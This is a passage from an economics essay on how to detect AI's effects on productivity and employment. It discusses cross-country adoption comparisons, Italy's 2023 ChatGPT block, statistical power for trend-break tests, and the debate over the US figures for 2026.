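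But scaling up a comparison between exposed and unexposed groups to the whole economy also relies on a model, one that assumes all spillovers are zero. Structural models at least make their assumptions visible, so other researchers can change them and see how the results change. Disagreement between models is useful because it shows which assumption needs better evidence.

### What comparison studies can supply

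Comparison studies can provide some of that evidence, since several of the numbers in these models describe relative effects.

| What the model needs | Can a comparison measure it? |
|---|---|
| Time or cost that AI saves on a task | Usually, with a randomised trial |
| Whether replacement outweighs growing demand for an occupation | Yes, if researchers know how easily workers move |
| How easily workers change occupation | Yes, for small shocks |
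| How many new tasks AI creates for people | Only those that appear in the groups under study |
| How much capital becomes available as its price rises | No |
| How many more people want to work when wages rise everywhere | No |
| How total spending and interest rates respond | No |

Trials can measure time savings well. If AI helps a programmer finish in six hours instead of eight, the two hours saved don't depend on how many other programmers have AI. But estimates vary widely. Korinek and colleagues use gains of 35% to 57% per task for mid-2026, based partly on field trials, while an estimate from conversations with Claude implies that people work about five times as fast. And a time saving isn't always a gain for the economy. The AI tool on Freelancer.com made tailored cover letters quicker to write, but employers then gave them less attention.

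Comparisons can also help estimate $\sigma$ and $\psi$, because Carpena and Galle's formula is about relative wages. A measured wage gap, together with an estimate of how easily workers move, shows whether AI mostly replaces an occupation's workers or increases demand for them. Carpena and Galle use early comparison studies in this way, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, to choose a plausible range for $\sigma$. This is a sounder use of those studies than scaling their results up to a national total, because the model predicts the same relative effect that the studies measure.

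Estimates of the supply of capital have to come from other evidence, because a higher price of capital affects exposed and unexposed firms alike.

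## Comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds

Some countries use AI far more than others, so economists could compare whole countries instead of relying on a model to estimate the national effects. If a Danish programmer becomes a teacher, or AI changes Danish wages, rents and taxes, those changes all happen within Denmark and count towards its total.

### Effects that stop at the border and effects that cross it

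Comparing countries captures only part of the missing intercept. Let $c_n$ be the part that stays within a country, such as displaced workers finding other jobs at home, and $c_w$ the part that reaches every country. Comparing occupations gives $b$, comparing countries gives $b + c_n$, and the effect of AI spreading throughout the world is $b + c_n + c_w$. In the first worked example, $b$ was −7. If job changes and the national policy response made $c_n$ +5, comparing countries would give −2.

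Some policies apply to several countries at once. Countries that use the euro share a central bank, so if it cut interest rates because of AI, France and Finland would both benefit, and any comparison between them would miss the effect of the cut.

Other effects cross borders. Borrowing by American data-centre companies can raise interest rates in Portugal, and their orders can raise chip prices for carmakers everywhere. If researchers use AI to discover a drug, it can treat patients in countries where few people use AI. Comparing countries would then understate AI's benefits, because non-adopters gain too. But if American companies replaced foreign call centres with AI, the countries that lost the contracts would do worse even if they used no AI themselves, which would make the adopters look better by comparison.

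$b + c_n$ may be the right number for a small country deciding whether to encourage AI use, because the country's choice barely affects the rest of the world. Forecasting that country's tax revenue also requires knowing how AI use elsewhere affects its exports and borrowing costs.

### How much AI each country uses

The broadest figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The estimates start from data that Microsoft's own software collects, adjusted for internet access, population and Microsoft's market share. The Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026 that the share in the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age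 population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) that some countries get a regional average because they lack enough data. The measure also leaves out AI features inside other software.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms instead. In 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI, with national shares ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). These figures go out of date quickly. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share in Finland rose by 17 percentage points in one year.

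The measures can disagree about which country is ahead. Microsoft put France at 47.8% in early 2026 and, in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, the United States at 31.3%. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries at the start of the year and found the opposite. 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries, and France was among the three lowest. Private use doesn't explain the reversal, because American workers also reported more use outside their jobs than workers in any of the European countries. A regression of national growth on AI use would therefore treat France as a high or low adopter depending on the source.

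### Few countries, and the rich adopt first

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that a country's mix of jobs predicts its AI use in data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. But it does not estimate AI's effects on wages or employment across countries, citing insufficient current data.

Countries with high AI use differ from others in ways that also affect growth. Bick and colleagues find that richer European countries have higher adoption. Across the eight countries with data on both, the correlation between adoption and the quality of firms' management is 0.81. Differences in workers, industries and firm size explain about 55% of the gap in worker adoption between the US and six European countries. Together with whether employers encourage AI use, they explain nearly all of it. Firms that are quick to encourage a useful new tool are probably good at other things too, so they might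 have outperformed others even without AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers 35 countries, finds that workers in exposed jobs were much more likely to use AI where work was already more digital.

The other difficulty is the number of countries. Bick and colleagues' surveys suggest that AI users save about 5.8% of their working hours. If 10 more workers in every 100 used AI, output per hour would rise by about 0.6%, or 0.3 percentage points a year over two years. Now suppose a researcher has 29 countries whose adoption rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, as they did in Europe in 2025, and whose annual growth varies by 1 point for unrelated reasons. The margin of error on the effect of 10 extra points of adoption is then

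$$1.96 \times \frac{1}{10\sqrt{29}} \times 10 \approx 0.36$$

percentage points a year. The researcher couldn't reliably distinguish the effect from zero, even if adoption were random.

*Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) shows how unstable cross-country estimates can be. It relates AI adoption to productivity growth in 20 rich countries between 2018 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT was released. Its five simplest regressions give coefficients from +0.055 to −0.006. The largest would mean that 10 more percentage points of adoption add over half a point to annual growth, while the smallest would mean a slight reduction.

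### Robots in 17 countries

Researchers can get many more observations by dividing each country into industries. The best-known example is *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which studied industrial robots in 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing, across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007.

An industry might buy robots because its sales are booming, which would make robots look more productive than they are. Graetz and Michaels therefore used instrumental variables based on the tasks that robots do relatively well, since an industry with many such tasks should adopt more robots regardless of its sales. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. In an earlier version of the paper, they put this contribution at one-sixth of all productivity growth. Robots also lowered output prices and reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment,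 but had no significant effect on total employment.

The employment result looks more favourable than the losses that regional comparisons found in the United States. But comparing industries doesn't show whether the workers who left a car factory found other jobs.

Estimating robots' contribution to growth from differences between industries also requires scaling up those differences, as with Chinese imports. The 0.36-point estimate would miss any gains that robots brought to industries with few of them. The fall in output prices suggests there were such gains, since other industries and foreign customers could buy the cheaper goods.

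### What country-industry data can identify

These studies often include a fixed effect for each country and another for each industry. The table shows what these effects remove. Its figures for annual productivity growth are invented, and the share of firms using AI is in brackets.

| | Software | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| High-adoption country | 6% (50%) | 3% (20%) |
| Low-adoption country | 3% (30%) | 1% (10%) |

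Software grew 3 points faster than construction in the high-adoption country and 2 points faster in the low-adoption one, a difference of 1 point. The adoption gap between the two industries was 30 points in the first country and 20 in the second, a difference of 10 points. The regression estimate would therefore be 1 more point of growth for every 10 more points of adoption.

Suppose one percentage point of each industry's growth in the high-adoption country came from AI also making accounting and advertising cheaper for everyone. Without that gain, the two industries would have grown by 5% and 2% instead of 6% and 3%. The regression would have given the same answer, because the country fixed effect absorbs the whole national gain. Comparing the countries' average growth, 4.5% and 2%, would include the gain, but it would also include every other reason the first country grew faster.

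Country-industry studies therefore produce estimates closer to $b$, with industries in place of occupations. They don't estimate $b + c_n$, even when they cover dozens of countries.

### AI adoption and productivity in Europe

Bick and colleagues use this design for AI, with ten industries in 29 European countries. Between 2022 and 2024, an additional 10 percentage points of firm adoption was associated with 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points more productivity growth a year. The same regression for 2015–2019, before generative AI, shows almost no relationship, which suggests that productivity wasn't already growing faster in the industries now using AI.

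The estimate is hard to reconcile with the time workers say they save. In Bick and colleagues' comparison of American industries, those where worker adoption was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 points more productivity growth between late 2022 and late 2025. Time savings would account for only about 0.6 of those 2.9 points. AI may help firms without saving anyone time, but the industries that adopted it may also have been growing faster for other reasons. The European regression uses adoption in 2025, after the growth it is meant to explain, so firms that had done well may have had more money to spend on AI. Its largest estimate also falls by almost half when Bick and colleagues leave out utilities, where productivity is especially volatile. They say their results aren't causal.

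They then apply the American industry estimate to the 11-point gap in workers' adoption of AI between the US and Europe. This implies about 3.2 points of extra American productivity growth since 2022. The calculation uses a difference between industries to predict a difference between economies, so it assumes that AI had no nationwide effects.

These comparisons show no clear link between adoption and employment, but the estimates are too imprecise to be reassuring. The 95% interval for the main 2022–2025 estimate runs from roughly a 3.4% loss in employment to a 2.2% gain for each 10-percentage-point increase in adoption. In the same specification, high-adoption industries were already adding jobs faster than others before the pandemic, so the two groups may not have followed parallel trends.

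Other recent studies also find productivity gains. Aldasoro and colleagues matched a European Investment Bank survey to company accounts for European and American firms. According to the review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), they found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, mainly in large firms. This estimate covers only adopting firms, so part of the gain could be business taken from rivals. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, written for a federation of chambers of commerce, uses fixed effects and finds a positive relationship between AI adoption and productivity across European countries. Fixed effects account for lasting differences in productivity between countries, but they don't rule out that a run of good years led firms to buy AI.

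### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Researchers can use sudden restrictions to avoid the problem of selective adoption, because a regulator's decision has little to do with how fast firms are growing. For example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block in late April.

Most of the research follows programmers on GitHub, where developers store and share code, because the site records their work by the minute. Kreitmeir and Raschky first reported a large drop in Italian output in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Their replacement paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), uses more developers and different measures of output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studies a longer period.

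| Study | Developers | Time after the block began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two workdays | Software releases fell by about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four workdays | No clear change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | The four-week block and four weeks after it | Productivity fell by 6.4% during the block |

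The 50% fall applies only to developers who listed an organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of them published a release on a typical day. The block lowered that share by only 1.2 percentage points, and releases recovered within days. In the later version, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two workdays of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these developers down, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT had just been distracting them.

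Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period, because software projects have long cycles of design, coding and testing. That is reasonable, but a longer period also gives other events more time to affect the countries differently. The disagreement shows that results can depend heavily on the period and the measure, even for a restriction with an exact start date.

Italians also quickly found ways around the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first workday. The increase faded over the next three days, probably because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way of hiding one's location, was about 9% higher that week. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot. The studies therefore measure the effect of making one chatbot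 less convenient, which is much smaller than the effect of having no AI.

Even a complete block would have shown little about AI's effects on the whole economy. Employers don't renegotiate wages or redesign jobs because a tool disappears for four weeks, especially if they expect it back. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few firms had reorganised around it. Even with a longer block, the comparison would have missed any interest-rate response, because Italy shares a central bank with the comparison countries, Austria, France, Spain and Portugal.

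Share prices adjust faster because investors try to anticipate future profits. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the block. But this compares firms within one country, so it can't show whether the Italian stock market as a whole lost value.

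### Building a comparison country

No single country is a close match for Italy, so Kreitmeir and Raschky used a form of synthetic control to study how people got round the block. The basic method builds a comparison country from a weighted mix of others. The researcher chooses weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so that the mix follows the treated country as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in period $t$ is the gap that opens up afterwards:

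$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}.$$

Here $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome in the treated country, $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in comparison country $j$, and $w_j$ is that country's weight. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more flexible version that estimates movements that EU countries share and how strongly each country responds to them.

Suppose a high-adoption country's productivity followed a mix of 60% country A and 40% country B until 2022. By 2026, its productivity index stands at 112 and the mix at 108, so the estimated effect of AI is 4 points. But suppose AI also raised productivity by 3 points in A and 1 point in B. Without AI, the mix would have reached

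$$108 - (0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1) = 105.8,$$

so the true effect is 6.2 points. The error is always the weighted average of AI's effects on the comparison countries.

Researchers studying Italy's ChatGPT block could compare Italy with the rest of the EU, which had no block. To measure the effects of AI's arrival, they would need comparison countries that barely use AI, and few of those resemble Denmark or Singapore. Countries with little AI use are mostly poor, and their productivity changes differently for many reasons besides AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries without access to ChatGPT. Several of these face war or sanctions, and China has its own capable chatbots. Saudi Arabia had risen to 25th in Microsoft's ranking of AI use by mid-2026. Microsoft's estimates are also least certain for Russia, Iran and parts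 of China, so researchers can't easily check how little AI people there use.

Researchers can instead compare countries that use AI heavily with countries that use it lightly, though this measures only the effect of the extra adoption. Such comparisons may get easier because adoption rates in European countries have been diverging. The standard deviation of the share of firms using AI doubled from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10 in 2025. If a government paid for AI subscriptions for its whole population for several years while similar neighbours didn't, that would provide a much better test than Italy's block. But the neighbours would still face the same world interest rates and chip prices, so the comparison would miss any effects AI has through those.

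## Looking for a break in whole-economy data

Economists can also compare an economy with its own past. They estimate how fast a series such as output per hour normally grows, project it forward, and check whether the actual figures depart from the projection. National totals include any effect AI has on interest rates, chip prices or bartenders' pay, so this method captures the common effects that comparisons between groups subtract, but it also captures the effects of everything else that happened at the same time.

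### How a trend-break test works

The simplest version is a regression on a single series:

$$g_t = \mu + d\,Post_t + e_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is growth in year $t$, $\mu$ is normal growth, and $Post_t$ is 1 once AI has arrived and 0 before. The error $e_t$ covers ordinary ups and downs, and $d$ is the break, the change in average growth. The regression has no time fixed effect because, with one observation per year, it would absorb $d$. The estimate of $d$ therefore includes the slope $b$, the missing intercept $c$, and any effects of foreign AI use that reach the country. But it also includes the effect of every other lasting change that began at about the same time, such as higher interest rates or lower immigration.

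Researchers also have to choose the date of the break. AI's effect on productivity could have started with ChatGPT's release or a year later, or might not have started yet. If researchers search the data for the date that gives the largest break, some date will seem to show a large one by chance. The estimate therefore has to be about three standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, instead of the usual two, according to standard tables for such searches.

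### How many years the test needs

Average growth over $n$ years has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of growth from year to year. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a break when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting $d = 2.8\,s/\sqrt{n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

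$$n = 7.84\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

The official index of output per hour in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database (*Private Nonfarm Business Sector*) gives a value for $s$. Between 1988 and 2024, its annual growth averaged 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points.

| Shift in annual growth | Years needed if normal growth is known | Years needed if normal growth is estimated from 35 earlier years |
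|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 66 | Impossible |
| 1 point | 17 | 32 |
| 2 points | 4 | 5 |
| 3 points | 2 | 2 |

The middle column assumes that researchers know what normal growth is. In practice they estimate it from past years, which adds error. With 35 past years of data, they can't reach an 80% chance of detecting a shift smaller than about 0.7 points, however long they wait.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat each year's growth as independent of the last. Growth averaged 3.1% from 1996 to 2004 and 0.9% from 2011 to 2018, so it can stay high or low for most of a decade even without AI. If 30% of each year's deviation from average growth carried over into the next, the number of years required would almost double. Quarterly data wouldn't shorten the wait much, since quarterly growth is far more erratic.

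A half-point rise in annual growth would leave output per hour 39% higher after 66 years than it would otherwise have been. The test is too weak for an effect of this size, but it would quickly detect a transformative one. It would pick up the extreme 2030 scenario in Korinek and colleagues' model almost at once, but could miss the modest one for decades.

A statistically significant break can be unrelated to AI. In 2020, output per hour rose by 5.5%, about 2.4 standard deviations more than usual, partly because lockdowns removed many low-paid service jobs from the average. In 2022, it fell by 1.6%.

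### Shocks that need little statistical machinery

US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, whereas it typically changes by one or two tenths of a percentage point a month. Massenkoff and McCrory note in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), an Anthropic report that contrasts AI with COVID-19, that detecting a jump that large doesn't require elaborate statistics.

They also consider a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations doubles from 3% to 6%. Their comparison of exposed and unexposed workers would detect this easily. But if nothing else changed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.75 points. An ordinary slowdown could cause the same rise, so the shock could be hard to identify from the national rate alone.

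Speed matters as well as size. If AI raised annual growth by 3 percentage points within a few months, few other explanations would fit. If the same rise took fifteen years, economists would eventually be sure that growth had changed, but they would have to separate AI's effect from the effects of changes in population, trade and government policy over that time.

### The American figures in late 2026

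US productivity is growing at a healthy rate, and employment has almost stopped growing. The table's productivity and pay figures come from the December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and its job figures from *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter | +2.4% | 1.5% a year in 2007–2019, 2.2% since 1947 |
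| Hours worked, year to the third quarter | +0.2% | 0.4% a year since late 2019 |
| Hourly pay after inflation, year to the third quarter | +0.7% | Output per hour, +2.4% |
| Labour's share of output, third quarter | 52.7% | Lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Payroll jobs, November | −6,000 | About +90,000 expected |
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |
| Labour force, past year | −1 million | |

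The employment figure alone doesn't show that an AI job crisis has started. Unemployment fell in the same month because people left the labour force. Rainey quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that firms can't create many jobs when almost everyone who wants one is employed. AI investment was also creating some jobs in manufacturing, which added 13,000 in November.

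The productivity series is also inconclusive, because the result depends on the baseline. According to FRED, output per hour grew by 2.3% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, an average of 2.5%. That is half a point above the average for 1988–2022, which suggests nothing unusual, since the margin of error on three years of data is about 1.6 points. But it is 1.4 points above the average for 2011–2019, when growth was slower and steadier, and that gap is about three times its standard error, which suggests a clear break. The choice of baseline depends on whether the 2010s were normal or unusually poor, which can't be tested with the later data.

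The starting year matters just as much. Productivity grew by 2.5% a year from 2022 to 2025 but by only 1.5% a year from 2021 to 2025, because the longer period includes the fall in 2022.

Labour's share looks more like a break. It was already at a record low of 54.1% in the first quarter, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), and has dropped further since. Most models predict a falling share if AI replaces workers. But labour's share is the labour cost of each unit of output divided by its price, so it also falls when firms raise prices faster than labour costs rise. Over the past year, labour costs per unit rose 1.8%, while nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit rose 18.7%. AI might explain part of the rise in profits, but so might anything else that lets firms charge more.

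### The dispute over AI and productivity

In early 2026, several prominent economists concluded that AI had begun to show in the national figures. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes how Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the payroll study of young workers, argued this in the *Financial Times*. The government had revised payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs, and producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had been sceptical but came to agree. He noted that productivity was 2.2% above the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) January 2020 forecast.

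A gap between the data and a pre-pandemic forecast could have opened before ChatGPT's release, though. Output per hour had already risen 7.7% between 2019 and 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They still expect large effects eventually.

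The most detailed sceptical case is *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS accepts that productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022, but says the data are too limited to attribute the increase to AI. Its preferred explanation is that firms hired too many people after the pandemic and then grew without replacing those who left. Productivity would grow faster while this lasted, then return to its old growth rate.

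Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CSIS article, lists the evidence. Much of it concerns total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. A San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts TFP for how intensively firms use their staff and machines rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official measure of TFP grew faster, by 0.8% in 2025.

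Weak TFP growth doesn't by itself rule out an effect of AI. If firms give each worker more computing power, output per hour rises but so does capital, and TFP may not change. CSIS reasonably replies that capital was growing more slowly than before. It also compared industries and found that over-hiring during the pandemic predicted later productivity gains, while none of six measures of AI use was a statistically significant predictor. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a real effect could easily miss significance with so few industries, and any gain that AI brought to all of them wouldn't show up.

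Other industry studies are slightly more favourable to AI:

- FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity in that sector growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy.
- Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains little of the change in what each industry contributes to the national total.
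- Syverson (2026) finds that sectors with more AI adoption contributed more to the acceleration, though it isn't clear that the pattern is more than chance.

By July, Furman credited AI with perhaps half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019, and said it might not be the main cause of the improvement (interview in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no AI miracle, because growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity.

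These positions are closer than they sound. Even if all of Furman's half a point arrived after ChatGPT, it comes to about 0.14 points a year. By the power formula, it would take more than 800 years to distinguish a shift that small from zero. More national productivity data can't settle such a small disagreement, although it could soon show that both sides were wrong if growth rose to 5%.

The Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its February 2026 forecasts, according to Huxiu, and each 0.1-percentage-point change in productivity growth alters the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years.

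### Occupational change and the natural rate of unemployment

The labour market offers other series to compare with their own past. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how quickly Americans' mix of occupations is changing in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). It uses a dissimilarity index:

$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o \left|\,s_{ot} - s_{o0}\,\right|,$$

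where $s_{ot}$ is occupation $o$'s share of employment in month $t$ and $s_{o0}$ is its share at the start. An index of 5% means that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The Budget Lab compared how fast the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed from 1984, for personal computers, and from 1996, for the internet. The mix has changed slightly faster since 2022 than in the earlier periods, by about one percentage point compared with the internet. But it was already changing quickly in 2021, before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval in the first three years and much weaker evidence against a slow one, since computers and the internet also took many years to change what people did for a living.

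The index covers the whole country, but like Hampole and colleagues' estimates, it uses shares of employment, so it can't measure AI's effect on total employment. If copywriters took jobs in cafés and total employment didn't fall, the index would still rise.

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), an NBER conference paper by two Federal Reserve economists, comes closer to an aggregate estimate. It studies how often people lose jobs and how quickly unemployed people find them. Since language models arrived, job-finding has fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among other groups, while changes in job loss have differed little. The highly exposed workers still have a lower unemployment rate than less exposed workers because they rarely lose their jobs.

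To turn these flows into an unemployment rate, let $l$ be the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month and $f$ the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment then settles at

$$u^* = \frac{l}{l+f}.$$

With a job-loss rate of 1.5% and a job-finding rate of 30%, unemployment settles at 4.8%. If the job-finding rate falls to 28.7%, unemployment settles at 5.0%. A change that few job seekers would notice therefore raises unemployment by 0.2 percentage points.

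Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains once the effects of the business cycle have faded, has risen by about this much since language models arrived. They separate each group's long-run trends from its cycles and then apply the formula. A second method, based on how unequal people's chances of finding work have become, gives an increase of 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points.

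The trend estimate doesn't subtract one group from another, so it can pick up a worsening that affects everyone. It can also pick up anything besides AI that has slowed hiring since 2022. Ahn and Carollo control for earlier trends, but three and a half years is a short time for distinguishing a lasting change from a long hiring slump. They describe the uncertainty as considerable and report recent signs of recovery in job-finding among the most exposed workers.

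### Late signals and false ones

Statistical agencies keep revising data for recent years, which matter most for detecting AI's effects. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put third-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6%, and a month later it raised the figure to 4.9%. The larger revision came earlier in the year, when the bureau reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. That change raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The 403,000 jobs behind Brynjolfsson's argument are about a quarter of 1% of US payrolls, so a single revision moved the level of productivity by half as much as the total contribution Furman attributes to AI.

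PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions also lowered the job counts for the two previous months by 78,000. Immigration makes employment even harder to measure. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) notes that benchmark data leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If their output is in GDP but their hours are missing, productivity looks higher than it is.

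A real effect can also appear late in the data, because firms have to invest before a new technology raises output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and it moves five of them to reorganising the business around AI. Measured output falls to 95 units, and measured productivity falls by 5%. The five are building something valuable, but the national accounts don't record most reorganisation and training as investment. A few years later, the firm produces 115 units with the same staff. Productivity then seems to have risen by 21% from its low point, but part of that gain is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

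Measured growth is therefore too low while firms build up this hidden capital and too high when they start to use it. Imas reports that when Brynjolfsson and the same two colleagues accounted for hidden investment related to computers and software, TFP was 15.9% above the official level. Furman thinks some firms are now in the early, costly stage of AI, most have barely begun, and perhaps a tenth already have large gains.

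Economists could use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing number, so they need to check its predictions. If it applies, firms should report heavy spending on training and redesign, and early adopters' productivity should recover before other firms' does. If adopters had been reorganising for ten years without becoming more productive, the simpler explanation would be that AI hadn't helped much.

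Some of AI's benefits may never appear in output statistics. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, estimate that about 97% of ChatGPT's weekly users in May 2025 were using the free version. National accounts mostly record what people pay for, so they capture little of what those users gained. When a company improves a paid model without changing the price, statisticians should count this as a price cut, but they often lack the data. AI built into search engines or office software is even harder to trace.

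Business use is different, because a law firm that uses free AI to handle more cases will eventually report more output. Coyle and Poquiz worry that the accounts won't show where that gain came from. They compare this with steam power, which would have appeared in such tables as more engines and more cotton, but not as the factory system that connected them. The US accounts have the same gap, since they contain no line item for measuring AI's economic impact, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*.

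Output missing from the statistics affects a trend-break test only if its share of total output changes. If the statistics had always left out 5% of output, growth rates would be unaffected. Free AI tools increase the missing share, so measured productivity growth will probably be somewhat too low while people are adopting the tools.

### Reading several series together

A single data series rarely identifies a cause, but different causes produce different combinations of changes across several series. The table lists the changes that each explanation for faster productivity growth would usually imply.

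| Explanation | Hours worked | Pay | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Weak, with rising unemployment | Lags behind productivity | Gains continue and spread |
| Firms absorb earlier over-hiring | Weak | Little change | Gains stop once staffing is back to normal |
| Fewer immigrants join the workforce | Weak, with low unemployment | Rises as workers become scarce | Hours stay weak |
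| A boom in AI investment | Strong in building and equipment | Rises in those trades | Gains fade if investment falls |

None of these explanations fits the American figures neatly. Flat hours, a shrinking labour force and 4% unemployment suggest a shortage of workers more than a shortage of jobs. But a shortage of workers should make pay rise quickly, and pay has risen only 0.7% in a year after inflation. Slow pay growth and the falling labour share fit an effect of AI better, though weak hiring after the pandemic could also produce them. More than one of these explanations probably applies.

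William Nordhaus used the same approach in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to ask whether computing was about to cause an explosion in growth. He starts from how easily information and computing can replace other inputs. As in Hulten's theorem, the effect on output depends on computing's share of spending. If computing grows by 20% a year, it adds 1 percentage point to growth when it accounts for 5% of spending, and 10 points when it accounts for 50%.

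If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, buyers switch to computing so heavily as it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, like Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 for tasks, that share falls and slower-growing inputs limit growth.

If an acceleration is approaching, productivity and wages should therefore grow faster each decade, capital should grow faster than output and take a rising share of income, and computers and software should become a larger part of the capital stock. Nordhaus found that most of the tests gave evidence against an approaching acceleration. The main exceptions were capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock, which were both rising, but so slowly that the acceleration would still be many decades away.

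The data behind those results predate modern language models. The 2026 figures allow a rough update:

| Sign of an acceleration | US evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rising above its historical rate | Barely: 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2% since 1947 |
| Capital taking a larger share of income | Yes: labour's share is at a record low |
| Wage growth accelerating | No: 0.7% after inflation in the past year |
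| Computing capital growing quickly | Yes: investment in data centres has climbed sharply |

The two signs that were positive before are still positive, and data-centre investment has made one of them much stronger. But Carollo and colleagues also report rising prices for memory chips and other data-centre inputs. In Nordhaus's account, growth accelerates because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a lasting chip shortage would slow the process.

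These tests are useful because a temporary boom is unlikely to pass all of them. But they would give little warning of a sudden acceleration, because they extrapolate from past trends, and a system that could do most human work might change the elasticity of substitution within a few years.

### What interest rates can reveal

Bond prices might give an earlier signal, because investors trade on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish develop this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of a 2023 essay. They use a standard equation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

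$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta g.$$

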